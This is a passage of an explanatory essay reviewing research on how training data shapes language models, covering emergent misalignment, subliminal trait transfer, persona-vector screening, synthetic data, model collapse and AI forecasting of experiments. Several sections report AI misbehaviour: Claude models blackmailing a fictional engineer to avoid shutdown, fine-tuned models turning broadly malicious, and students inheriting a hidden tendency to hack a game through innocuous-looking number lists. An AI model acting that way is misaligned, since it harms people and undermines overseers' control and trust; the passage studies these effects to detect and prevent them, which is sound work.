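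Evans tentatively suggests that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. Pretraining text contains many people who are bad in general and very few who behave badly only when writing Python, so a generally bad character fits the new examples more easily. If this is right, the outcome depends on both the 6,000 examples and the model's prior, which comes from its pretraining text.

The explanation also makes it easier to anticipate similar results. Evans's group later fine-tuned a model on 90 facts about a person that together matched Hitler's biography, and the model began to answer as Hitler. Each fact, such as a taste in music, was harmless on its own, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would have approved them all.

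### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from text that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
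2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for a few animals with Qwen2.5-7B. They also proved from the learning rule that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher. The proof does not establish how large the effect will be after thousands of steps.

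Nief and colleagues found that the effect is strong only under some training settings. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4%. The effect was weak or absent at very low or very high ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

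The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Removing the system prompt that the student had seen in training lowered the 50.4% to 12.9%. In another case, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the prompt from training and in 0.9% with a different one. A developer who tested that student only with the second prompt would have missed the effect.

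More recent experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond favorite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on unrelated data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. Other students, trained only on numbers from a teacher with a hidden tendency to cheat, tried to hack a game in 58.3% of attempts. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model's scores can also pass on a trait, though only for some combinations of trait and student.

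Reading the number lists in the cat experiment doesn't help predict their effect, because they contain no clue to it. Betley and colleagues had also trained a model on number lists, from a teacher instructed to be "evil and misaligned", but those lists often contained numbers such as 666 and 911, which a reader might notice. The same list also tends to affect a copy of the teacher more than an unrelated model, so its effect doesn't depend on the text alone. It would be more useful to know which model wrote the data and whether the student is a version of that model.

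### Forecasting a shift before fine-tuning

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed using persona vectors to screen datasets before training. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. To find the vector for a trait such as flattery, they have the model answer questions with and without the trait, then subtract the average activations without it from the average with it. To screen a dataset, they run the model on each answer in the dataset and on the model's own answer to the same prompt. If the activations for the dataset's answers lie further along the vector on average than those for the model's own answers, fine-tuning on the dataset should strengthen the trait.

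They reported correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model showed the trait afterward. These correlations support the idea behind the method. But the method screens data without fine-tuning, and the distance is known only after fine-tuning, so the correlations don't measure how accurately the screening predicts the trait.

In subliminal learning, a simple test of the teacher predicts fairly well how strongly a student will pick up a trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes adding the trait's direction to the teacher's activations and checking whether the teacher then shows the trait. Success on this test had a correlation of 0.75 with how well the student picked up the trait. The test failed for preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students did not learn those preferences.

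Some side effects also follow a pattern. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student model that picks up one preference also tends to pick up similar ones. The experiments covered 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colors. The pattern of effects between groups was moderately similar across five models, with median correlations of 0.72 for cities, 0.46 for animals and 0.59 for colors.

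*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) deals with a later stage. Its researchers fine-tuned models to show a trait on one subject and measured how often the trait appeared on others. The two rates often followed a straight line after a standard transformation:

Φ⁻¹(rate on a new subject) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a is 1 and b is −1, a model that shows the trait in 50% of its answers on the training subject will show it in about 16% on the new one, and a model at 84% will show it in about 50%. Someone who has already fitted the line can predict a later model's rate on the new subject without testing it there, but still has to fine-tune the model and measure its rate on the training subject.

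All these methods require someone to name the trait in advance. Searching for shortcut features by counting has the same limitation. Persona vectors could probably have flagged the insecure code as a source of malice, but before 2025 few people would have thought to check a coding dataset for it.

### Which texts improved Claude's behavior

Anthropic had to find training texts that would change Claude's behavior in situations unlike those in the texts. In earlier tests, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such scenarios after fine-tuning on different texts.

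| Fine-tuning data | Misbehavior in the test scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Claude refuses to misbehave in similar scenarios (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same, but Claude also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| Claude advises users on their own ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About as low as the best results from similar scenarios |

Claude refuses every time in both of the first two datasets, so someone who checked only what Claude did in each transcript would have rated them equally good. The advice dataset resembles the test least, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only comments on it. It worked as well with about 1/28 as much text, and it also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of the model's behavior. Training on scenarios like those in the test did little to improve the audit result.

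The details of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories involved blackmail. When the researchers turned the documents into conversations with the same content, models learned the facts less well.

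They had expected the documents and stories to help because they thought that Claude, in situations its safety training hadn't covered, was falling back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of whom behave badly in science fiction. This theory about the prior, which resembles Evans's explanation of the insecure-code result, was right about the direction of the effect, but it predicted nothing more specific. They found the best datasets by trying many variants, and they call several results surprising. They also write that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict what these methods will do in new settings.

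### What has to be trained first

Most of these methods avoid retraining, but they all start from a trained model.

| Method | What has to exist already | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | Hundreds of thousands of networks trained on parts of the data | The average result of training on another part |
| MAGIC | The trained model and a record of its training run | The effect of removing a small part of the data |
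| Persona vectors | The model before fine-tuning | Which known traits a new dataset will strengthen |
| Steering the teacher | The teacher model | Which preferences its number lists will pass on |

This is a minor restriction for fine-tuning, because the pretrained model already exists and running it on a new dataset takes far less computation than training it on that dataset. These forecasts are measurements of the data and the model together. The same lists of numbers can change one model and be harmless to another, so no statistic of the lists alone could predict their effect.

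Before pretraining from scratch, there is no model to run. A developer could compute attributions on a small model and hope that they hold for the large one, which seems reasonable for rough estimates of loss. But this would have been a poor way to discover the effect of insecure code on GPT-4o, since the same data had almost no such effect on GPT-4o-mini.

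## Can computer-generated data replace natural data?

A researcher who could generate suitable training data would not need to collect any. Some computer-generated data come from hand-written rules and random processes, such as a program that draws fractals, and contain little information about the world. Other data come from trained models, which can write text or draw pictures but have already learned from natural data. If rule-generated data worked as well as photographs or English text, networks would depend much less on natural data than the argument against deduction assumes. Networks trained successfully on model-generated data might still depend on natural data indirectly.

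### Learning to see from fractals and noise

Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, trained image networks to tell families of fractals apart, then fine-tuned them on photographs. In some tests this worked better than training first on photographs. *Pre-training Vision Transformers with Formula-driven Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a network reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet after training first on images generated from formulas, compared with 81.8% after training first on photographs from a larger collection. Nakamura, Kataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-training Vision Transformers with Very Limited Synthesized Images*, used 21,000 formula images to match the results of training first on 14 million photographs.

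After the first stage of training, the networks in the 2022 and 2023 comparisons trained on more than a million labeled ImageNet photographs. In 2021, Hugo Touvron and colleagues reached 81.8% accuracy by training a network of the same design on those photographs alone, so the first stage may not matter much in these comparisons, whatever images it uses.

In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) trained a network only on abstract patterns from short graphics programs. The network learned to turn any image into a list of numbers. To label a photograph, they found the labeled photographs with the most similar numbers and took the most common label. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for networks trained on different images. Places is a collection of photographs of scenes.

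| Training images | ImageNet | Flowers | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 1.8 | 11.2 | 1.9 |
| Abstract patterns | 37.9 | 75.2 | 27.1 |
| Places | 47.3 | 59.5 | 19.1 |
| ImageNet | 68.9 | 83.4 | 55.2 |

The abstract patterns worked better than real scenes as training data for recognizing flowers and birds, perhaps because a network trained on scenes uses capacity on distinctions that don't help with either. The patterns were clearly worse on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the gap to objects whose parts look different from one another. A network trained on photographs gives the hub and spokes of a bicycle wheel similar numbers, while the one trained on patterns gives them unrelated numbers. Abstract patterns don't contain the contingent fact that these parts make up a wheel.

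Computer-generated patterns may also depend indirectly on photographs. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021) reports that training images can be artificial but must be varied and share certain properties with natural images. Researchers know those properties from measuring photographs.

### Brackets, logic and cellular automata before English

For language models, the usual method is to train briefly on rule-generated sequences, a stage called pre-pretraining, and then on text. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty et al., 2025) used strings of brackets. In one of its artificial languages the brackets nest, as in ([{}]), and in another they may cross, as in ([{])}. Predicting a closing bracket depends on which brackets opened earlier, much as predicting a verb's form depends on a subject several words back. Pre-pretraining on random strings made the model worse at English, as did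 pre-pretraining on too many bracket strings.

Hu and colleagues used theory to predict that a language would help if it has a hierarchical structure, as English does, and if a transformer can learn it in a way that extends to longer strings. The theory was a useful guide, since crossing brackets meet both conditions and worked best. But it did not rank the languages reliably. Nested brackets of 64 types, which fail the second condition, gave a lower loss than nested brackets of one type, which meet both.

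Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained a language model to predict changes in grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A small neural network with random weights repeatedly updates every cell based on its own state and its neighbors' states. Each sequence uses a different random network, so the language model can predict the changes only by working out the rule from earlier grids, which is a form of in-context learning.

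*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used simple procedures such as sorting a list or removing duplicates. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) used the steps of formal proofs.

| Study | Rule-generated data | Training that followed | Gain over training on natural data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Brackets | 1.6 billion tokens of web text | Same loss with 33% fewer tokens |
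| Jiang and colleagues | Sorting and similar procedures | Up to 10.5 billion tokens of web text, code or mathematics | Same loss with 45% less web text, 33% less code or 14% less mathematics |
| Lee and colleagues | Cellular automata | 98 billion tokens of web text | Same perplexity with about 37% fewer tokens; final perplexity 6% lower |
| Cheng and colleagues | Formal proofs | About 100 billion tokens of web text | Final perplexity 1% lower |

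In the run by Lee and colleagues, 164 million tokens of cellular automata data reduced the text needed by about 37 billion tokens, or more than 200 tokens of text for each token of automata data. But the loss falls so slowly late in training that even a small improvement takes a lot of text to match. Lowering perplexity by 6% lowers the loss by only 0.06.

Cheng and colleagues found a larger benefit on 17 tests of particular skills, such as reading comprehension and forming words. The model trained first on proofs reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens and finished at 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary model. However, the researchers kept only tests on which at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80%, which favors pre-pretraining.

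The gains from brackets are also unreliable. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tried four kinds of bracket data with six European languages and two tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens), and trained each of the 48 combinations three times with different random seeds. For their smallest models, brackets helped in all three runs in 20 combinations, hurt in all three in 6, and had mixed effects in 22. If brackets made no difference, about 6 combinations would be expected to improve in all three runs by chance, so the effect is probably real but often too weak to show in a single run. Riazhskykh and colleagues point out that the 33% saving in the table comes from a single run.

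Lee and colleagues used several seeds, so their evidence is stronger. It is unclear, however, how the gain changes with model size. On one collection of web text, the gain rose from 4% to 6% as models grew from 1.6 billion to 3 billion weights. On another, it fell from 8.6% at 400 million weights to 5.8% at 3 billion.

All these models still needed billions of tokens of natural data. Cheng and colleagues discarded the part of the network that represented logical symbols before training on English, because the symbols don't correspond to words. Data generated from rules can teach a model to keep track of what came earlier, but it doesn't contain facts such as the capital of France. Natural data also helped researchers choose the rules. By training on code, web text and mathematics, Lee and colleagues found that simpler automata worked better for code and more complex ones for the other two.

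### Text written by trained models

A trained model can supply words and facts as well as structure. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested how useful text generated by a model is for training. They trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion weights each, on up to 200 billion tokens of text. To generate the data, they had a model with 7 billion weights rewrite web pages, either as clear prose or as questions and answers, and write new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages.

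Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web pages alone. But with large amounts of training text, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as web pages alone. For pages rewritten as clear prose, the best share was consistently about 30%. Textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss than web pages. A mixture with one third textbooks reached a lower loss than web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks never did.

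The natural text in this comparison was unfiltered Common Crawl. Rewriting a page as clear prose removes much of its clutter, so a good filter might have achieved part of the same speed-up. Comparing word frequencies would have led to the wrong choice of dataset. Common Crawl matched the word frequencies of the test texts more closely than the generated text did, and it covered more words, but the mixtures gave a lower loss.

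In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found that a much higher share of computer-generated data worked best, between 60% and 80%. They judged models by 12 benchmarks instead of by their loss on ordinary text, which probably explains much of the difference. They also used models to rewrite pages into formats that resemble exam material, such as mathematics problems and tables with questions.

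In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, a model trained only on pages rewritten as mathematics problems scored 15.2 on average, compared with 13.8 for one trained on DCLM, the best web dataset they tried. A model trained on pages rewritten as tutorials scored 12.3, or 14.3 when the tutorials were mixed equally with web text. Adding web text mainly restored performance on common-sense tests such as HellaSwag. Generated text alone can therefore beat natural text on a benchmark average, but Niklaus and colleagues warn that a higher score may reflect a match with the benchmarks' format rather than better data.

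Larger models did not necessarily write better training text. Kang and colleagues got better results from a generator with 8 billion weights than from one with 3 billion, but 70 billion brought no further improvement. Niklaus and colleagues found that a generator with about 1 billion weights was usually enough. Variety in the text mattered more than following the requested format. When asked for mathematics problems, Qwen3 followed the format perfectly in a sample of 1,000, while SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, gave complete solutions only 68% of the time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. In a larger sample, 76% of Qwen3's outputs began with the same word, "Problem".

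### Can generated text be enough on its own?

Microsoft's Phi-1.5 (2023) was trained mostly on generated textbooks and matched much larger models on some tests, but later Phi models went back to including selected web pages. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias, describes SYNTH, a generated dataset of about 80 billion tokens. To make it, Pleias started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles and had language models turn each passage into many questions, with reasoning and answers.

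A model with 600 million weights, trained on SYNTH alone, came within 4.7 percentage points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 on open-ended ones. It had trained on 158 billion tokens, counting repeats, while Qwen3 had trained on about 36 trillion. Identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDF files did far worse, even after extra training on conversations and exam questions.

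Niklaus and colleagues had tested an earlier release of SYNTH and reached the opposite conclusion. In their setup, SYNTH scored 10.0 and DCLM scored 13.8. The studies probably disagree partly because SYNTH consists largely of questions and answers, some of them multiple-choice, so a model trained on it does best on tests that resemble it. The studies also used different natural datasets, and neither compared SYNTH with web text under both kinds of test.

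The token count also leaves out the natural text behind SYNTH. Google's Gemma 3, which generated much of SYNTH, had been trained on trillions of tokens, and a more capable model had supplied examples for Gemma to imitate. The method reduces how much text the new model needs, but it depends on older models that have already been trained.

The Wikipedia articles largely determine which subjects the new model can answer questions about accurately. When the researchers asked their largest model about subjects from those articles, it declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of the checkable claims in its answers were correct. For subjects from other Wikipedia articles, it declined 67% of the time, and 62% of its checkable claims were correct. A model with a similar number of active parameters, trained on web text, declined 7% of the time on these other subjects, and 81% of its checkable claims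 were correct.

Larger projects mix generated and natural text. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes how the company combined more than 10 trillion generated tokens with 10 trillion web tokens to train Arcee AI's Trinity models. The company had over 100 times as much generated text as SYNTH, but still considered web text worth including.

### How rare words disappear

Model collapse is the deterioration that can occur when successive generations of models train on text from earlier models. In a very simple example, a model learns only how often each word occurs in a 1,000-word text. It then generates a new 1,000-word text by drawing words at random with those frequencies. The next model learns from the new text, and so on.

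A word that occurs once in the original has a chance of (1 − 1/1000)^1000, or about 37%, of not being drawn. If it is not drawn, it can never return, because the next model assigns it a probability of zero. The table shows the chance that a word has disappeared after several generations.

| Occurrences in the original text | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
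| 10 | less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Each word's expected frequency stays the same, whether the word is rare or common, but by chance most rare words disappear and a few become more common. Common words last much longer. The chance that two words picked at random from the text are different takes about 690 generations to halve. Eventually the text would consist of a single word repeated 1,000 times, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse.

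*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) demonstrated the problem in a real language model, Meta's OPT-125m. The researchers fine-tuned each generation of the model on text written by the previous one. In one example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails.

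Real models have two sources of error besides random sampling. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and even if it can, training may not find the best weights. Unlike sampling error, these errors can push every generation in the same direction.

### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

Shumailov and colleagues had already found that performance got only slightly worse when they kept a random tenth of the original text in every generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse comes from throwing old data away. Its experiments confirmed that models deteriorate when each generation's text replaces the previous generation's, but the models did not collapse when the new text was added to all the earlier text, including the original. The paper also proves that, for a simple kind of model, the error stays below a fixed limit however many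 generations follow.

The word example shows why. If every new text joins the pile, no original word can disappear, and each new text makes up a smaller part of the whole. The expected squared error in a word's frequency can then grow to at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

times its value for the original text. If each text replaces the last, the error grows by roughly its original value in every generation.

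*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), however, cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues also proved a result they call strong model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes it as showing that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving further.

Some of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions, some of which conflict. Under one of them, a model has collapsed if more data no longer reduces its error, even if the error is tiny. Suppose that 0.1% of a training set comes from a model that never uses a certain word. The training set will then understate the word's frequency by 0.1%. Adding more data in the same proportions would never correct this error, but few people would notice it.

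Kang and colleagues' results also suggest that the theory doesn't apply equally to all generated text. Rewritten web pages did no visible harm, while large shares of generated textbooks raised the loss much as the theory predicts. A rewritten page stays close to something a person wrote, whereas a generated textbook keeps little more than the topic of a web page. But they tested only one generation, so their experiment can't rule out damage that builds up over many generations.

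Researchers have since studied which conditions lead to collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from one another. A model in such a network can train entirely on generated text without collapsing, provided that the model it learns from draws only on stable sources. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) show that theoretical versions of common precautions, such as cleaning the data and marking generated text, work in some settings and fail in others.

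Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that the harm would fall mostly on communities with little text online. This follows from the word example, since a small language is rare in a collection of the world's text. A model could lose much of its ability in that language while its average loss barely changed.

### Sampling from a model instead of a corpus

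A researcher trying to predict what a network will learn can conveniently use a trained model in place of a collection of text. The model can generate as many samples as needed, and the researcher can compute the same statistics from them, such as how often pairs of tokens repeat. Niklaus and colleagues generated about 33 million tokens per GPU-hour, which costs about 6 cents per million tokens at $2 an hour. A model can also assign a probability to a sentence that no corpus contains.

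Researchers who use text generated by a language model are still measuring natural data indirectly. They have not deduced the statistics of English, because the model learned them from English text. The model also reproduces those statistics imperfectly. For example, three quarters of the mathematics exercises Qwen3 generates begin with the word "Problem", so a researcher relying on its output would overestimate how common that opening is.

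The missing items are harder to notice than the repeated ones. In the word example, a statistician could use a second-generation text to estimate roughly how many words had disappeared, but not which ones. Identifying them requires the original text or a fresh sample from the same source. A small sample is enough to check common words, but a researcher needs about 3 million words of natural text to have a 95% chance of seeing a word that occurs once in a million, no matter how good the model is.

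## Can more capable researchers predict results without running the experiments?

Companies also use trained models as researchers that propose experiments and write the code for them. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgment, explains that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result can skip it and save the computing power for experiments whose results are uncertain. Since 2025 several groups have measured how well people and models can predict results.

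### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first test of this kind, built from conference papers. Each question describes two ideas, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and names a set of benchmarks. The forecaster predicts which idea does better on more of them. The dataset has 6,000 pairs of ideas for training and 1,585 for testing.

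OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of the test pairs right, even with a tool for searching earlier papers. After fine-tuning on the outcomes of the 6,000 training pairs, it got 77% right. Fine-tuning it to write out its reasoning before answering did not improve its accuracy.

The first figure may understate the model's ability. Wen and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so guessing at random each time would score 25% rather than 50%. A model that chose the same option in both orders for 80% of pairs, and was right on 65% of those, would score 52%. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites other studies in which models chose the better option more often than chance.

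For comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs on language-processing topics they knew well. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). Picking the best expert on each topic after the fact would have given 27 (60.0%). The sample is too small to establish that the system is better than good experts, but the results are fairly strong evidence that the experts had little foresight.

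A model could also score well if the results were in its training data or search results. Every test pair therefore included at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data end, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. The system still got 63.6% right on unpublished projects, which could not have appeared in either source.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on shortcuts. It was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, so it wasn't simply choosing the newer idea, which might have worked because papers usually report that their own new method wins. The system slightly favored longer descriptions, but adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't mislead it.

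### Forecasting the result itself

In later tests, models predict a number instead of making a choice. In *TasteVal*, they read the description of an experiment and predict its score. The simplest baseline repeats the last score. Models have closed half the gap between this baseline's error and the irreducible error that no forecaster could avoid. If the trend continues for four years, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030. Even a small remaining error would matter, since good datasets and mixtures often differ by less than a percentage point.

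In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models as forecasters, using more than 2,600 records of experiments on pretraining, later training and the use of finished models. The experiments had taken over 171,000 H100 hours, an average of about 66 hours each. The researchers found that adding research knowledge could improve the forecasters' rankings more than switching models or having them reason for longer.

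*MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained to predict what a machine-learning program will do when it runs. A forecaster can predict many of the scores from general statistics for the task, without understanding the particular program. Predicting why a program will fail is harder, because changing one line can produce a different error. The model was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time.

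Even moderately accurate forecasts can be useful. Suppose that 10 out of 100 ideas work, and that a forecaster rates a working idea above a failing one 77% of the time. If the ratings follow bell curves, the 20 highest-rated ideas will include about five of the ten that work, compared with two in a random 20. The researcher gets two and a half times as many successes from the same computing power, but still has to run 20 experiments. The practical benefit is less clear. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models matched or beat leading ones at comparing ideas, but it doesn't measure how much their shortlists would improve a research project.

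### Are results about data harder to predict?

There seems to be no direct comparison yet of how well forecasters predict the effects of changes to the data and changes to the method. A fair comparison would ask the same forecasters about both kinds of change, with effects of similar size.

Indirect evidence suggests that the effects of data are harder to predict than the effects of methods. People's ratings of web pages were almost no help in predicting which filter would produce the best model, and the effects of fine-tuning on insecure code surprised safety researchers. One reason may be that a page of text can describe most methods completely, while a description of a dataset omits nearly all of its contents. For example, "lists of random three-digit numbers" accurately describes the data in the subliminal learning experiments but omits which model wrote them, the detail that turned out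 to matter most.

The two are also hard to separate, because whether a method works can depend on the data. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. One of their best ideas combined those labels with the strong model's own preferences. It did well on public data, but when the researchers tried it on Anthropic's production data, the gain was only 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. The model's preferences on those data were too weak to correct the labels, which someone who knew only the method could not have predicted. The researchers suspect that a better way of asking for the preferences would have helped.

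### Can skill replace computing power?

Tom Davidson's 2025 note for Forethought makes a detailed case that better researchers could keep AI progress going with a fixed supply of computers. It begins with an objection based on a formula that economists use for factories:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is computing power and L is research labor, each equal to 1 today. ρ describes how easily labor can replace computing power. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, Y cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however many researchers there are. With ρ = −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing, unlimited labor would speed up progress about sixfold. With ρ = −0.2, the limit is 32-fold.

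Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, because researchers have options that factories don't. They can run smaller experiments and extrapolate, stop unpromising runs early, and design experiments so that they learn more from each one. More efficient algorithms also let them run more experiments on the same computers. There are also several routes to better AI, such as building better tools around existing models, so progress would stall only if all of them needed more computing power.

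Critics may reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson answers that progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though training runs have grown faster than the supply of computers, so the world can run fewer of these experiments. This is a good argument against the claim that the number of large experiments strictly limits progress. It doesn't show that researchers learned to do without experiments, since they were running a great many small ones.

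How much early stopping saves depends on the kind of training. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares ways of predicting the rest of a run from its beginning. On one collection of pretraining runs, a model trained on past runs had a normalized error of 0.123, compared with 0.349 for fitting a power law. On reinforcement learning runs, the same model did worse than assuming the score would not change. A developer could therefore stop a poor pretraining run early with some confidence, but might cancel a reinforcement learning run that was about to improve.

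Small experiments can mislead too. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% of the computation at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory that tested it only at the smaller scale might reject it. Davidson expects this to slow progress only slightly, mainly because companies probably measure their gains every few months, before their training runs have grown much.

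The 2025 note also includes an extreme case, which Davidson tentatively credits to Ryan Greenblatt. With unlimited AI researchers, some could do a network's arithmetic in their heads and so learn the result of an experiment without running it. Davidson says this won't be feasible and uses it only to show that thought can in principle replace computing power completely.

But an AI's thinking also runs on computers. A language model with 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion operations for every token it writes. If it needs ten tokens to multiply two numbers, it uses two trillion operations to do the work of one. Simulating a small training run of 10¹⁹ operations this way would take 2 × 10³¹ operations, about 40,000 times as many as the largest training runs, using Mohri and colleagues' figure for those runs. The simulation would also need the training examples, because the gradient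 at every step depends on them. A formula can be a shortcut, as it was for kernel regression, but somebody has to find it first, and it may still need measurements of the data.

### Judgment that comes from experiments

The opposing view is that research taste is accumulated experience. Researchers gain it by observing experiments, their own or other people's, and lose it as they forget and as the field moves on. If so, halving the number of experiments would leave researchers with fewer results now and worse judgment in choosing the next experiments.

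What researchers learn about training data can go out of date quickly. Li and colleagues' classifier was the best quality filter in 2024, but picking documents at random worked better for ClimbMix in 2026.

Thinking for longer can only partly replace experience. Suppose a researcher uses extra thinking time to propose more experiments, the value of the proposals follows a bell curve, and the researcher can always recognize the best one. The best of 10 proposals is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in proposals helps less than the last, even with perfect recognition. Real researchers can do better by improving on earlier proposals instead of starting afresh each time.

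AI systems that do research may also accumulate experience faster than people, because copies of a model can share their results directly and read the records of more experiments than any person could in a lifetime. But this experience wouldn't give them judgment about a kind of data that nobody had tried.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes AI agents that outperformed human researchers, at least partly by running many quick experiments. It scores each method from 0, for no improvement on the weak teacher, to 1, for doing as well as training on correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days by repeatedly training small models and submitting the predictions for scoring, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. Several of the approaches that worked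 were ones the human researchers had expected to fail, so anyone who had ruled them out on that basis would have missed them.

### How much does an AI researcher already know about text?

An AI researcher has already learned from an enormous sample of text, unlike the reasoner in the argument against deduction, who has seen no data. It doesn't need to deduce that a few words make up much of English, or which city's name follows "the capital of France is". For ordinary text, it largely doesn't need to collect samples, but only because its training already included them.

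A model may learn a statistic without being able to report it. GPT-4 decoded rot-13 better than rot-12, which reflected how common the two ciphers are, but it may not have been able to report how much more common rot-13 is. A researcher can get at such knowledge by sampling from the model, but that means measuring it rather than deducing it.

Models also seem to have trouble using what they have learned. Wen and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's rise from 51.9% to 77% as elicitation, meaning that fine-tuning brought out an ability the model already had. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 6,000 pairs, it rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the pairs can't have been enough to teach the whole skill. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weaker model, and its training data end in September 2021, so its smaller gain could be due to lower ability, a lack of recent knowledge, or both.

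General knowledge of research was not enough either. In a test on 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 38.8% with the abstracts of related papers and 53.0% with summaries of the full papers. The full papers contain details that abstracts leave out, such as ablations and comparisons with specific competing methods. Like the benefit of added knowledge in Wang, Liu and colleagues' study, this improvement suggests that good forecasts rely heavily on the results of earlier experiments.

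*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) prompts the forecasting model to distinguish analogies with past experiments from predictions based on a mechanism. Only the second kind comes close to deduction. But a model's account of its own reasoning may be unreliable, so a better test would be to withhold the past results and measure how accurate the predictions still are.

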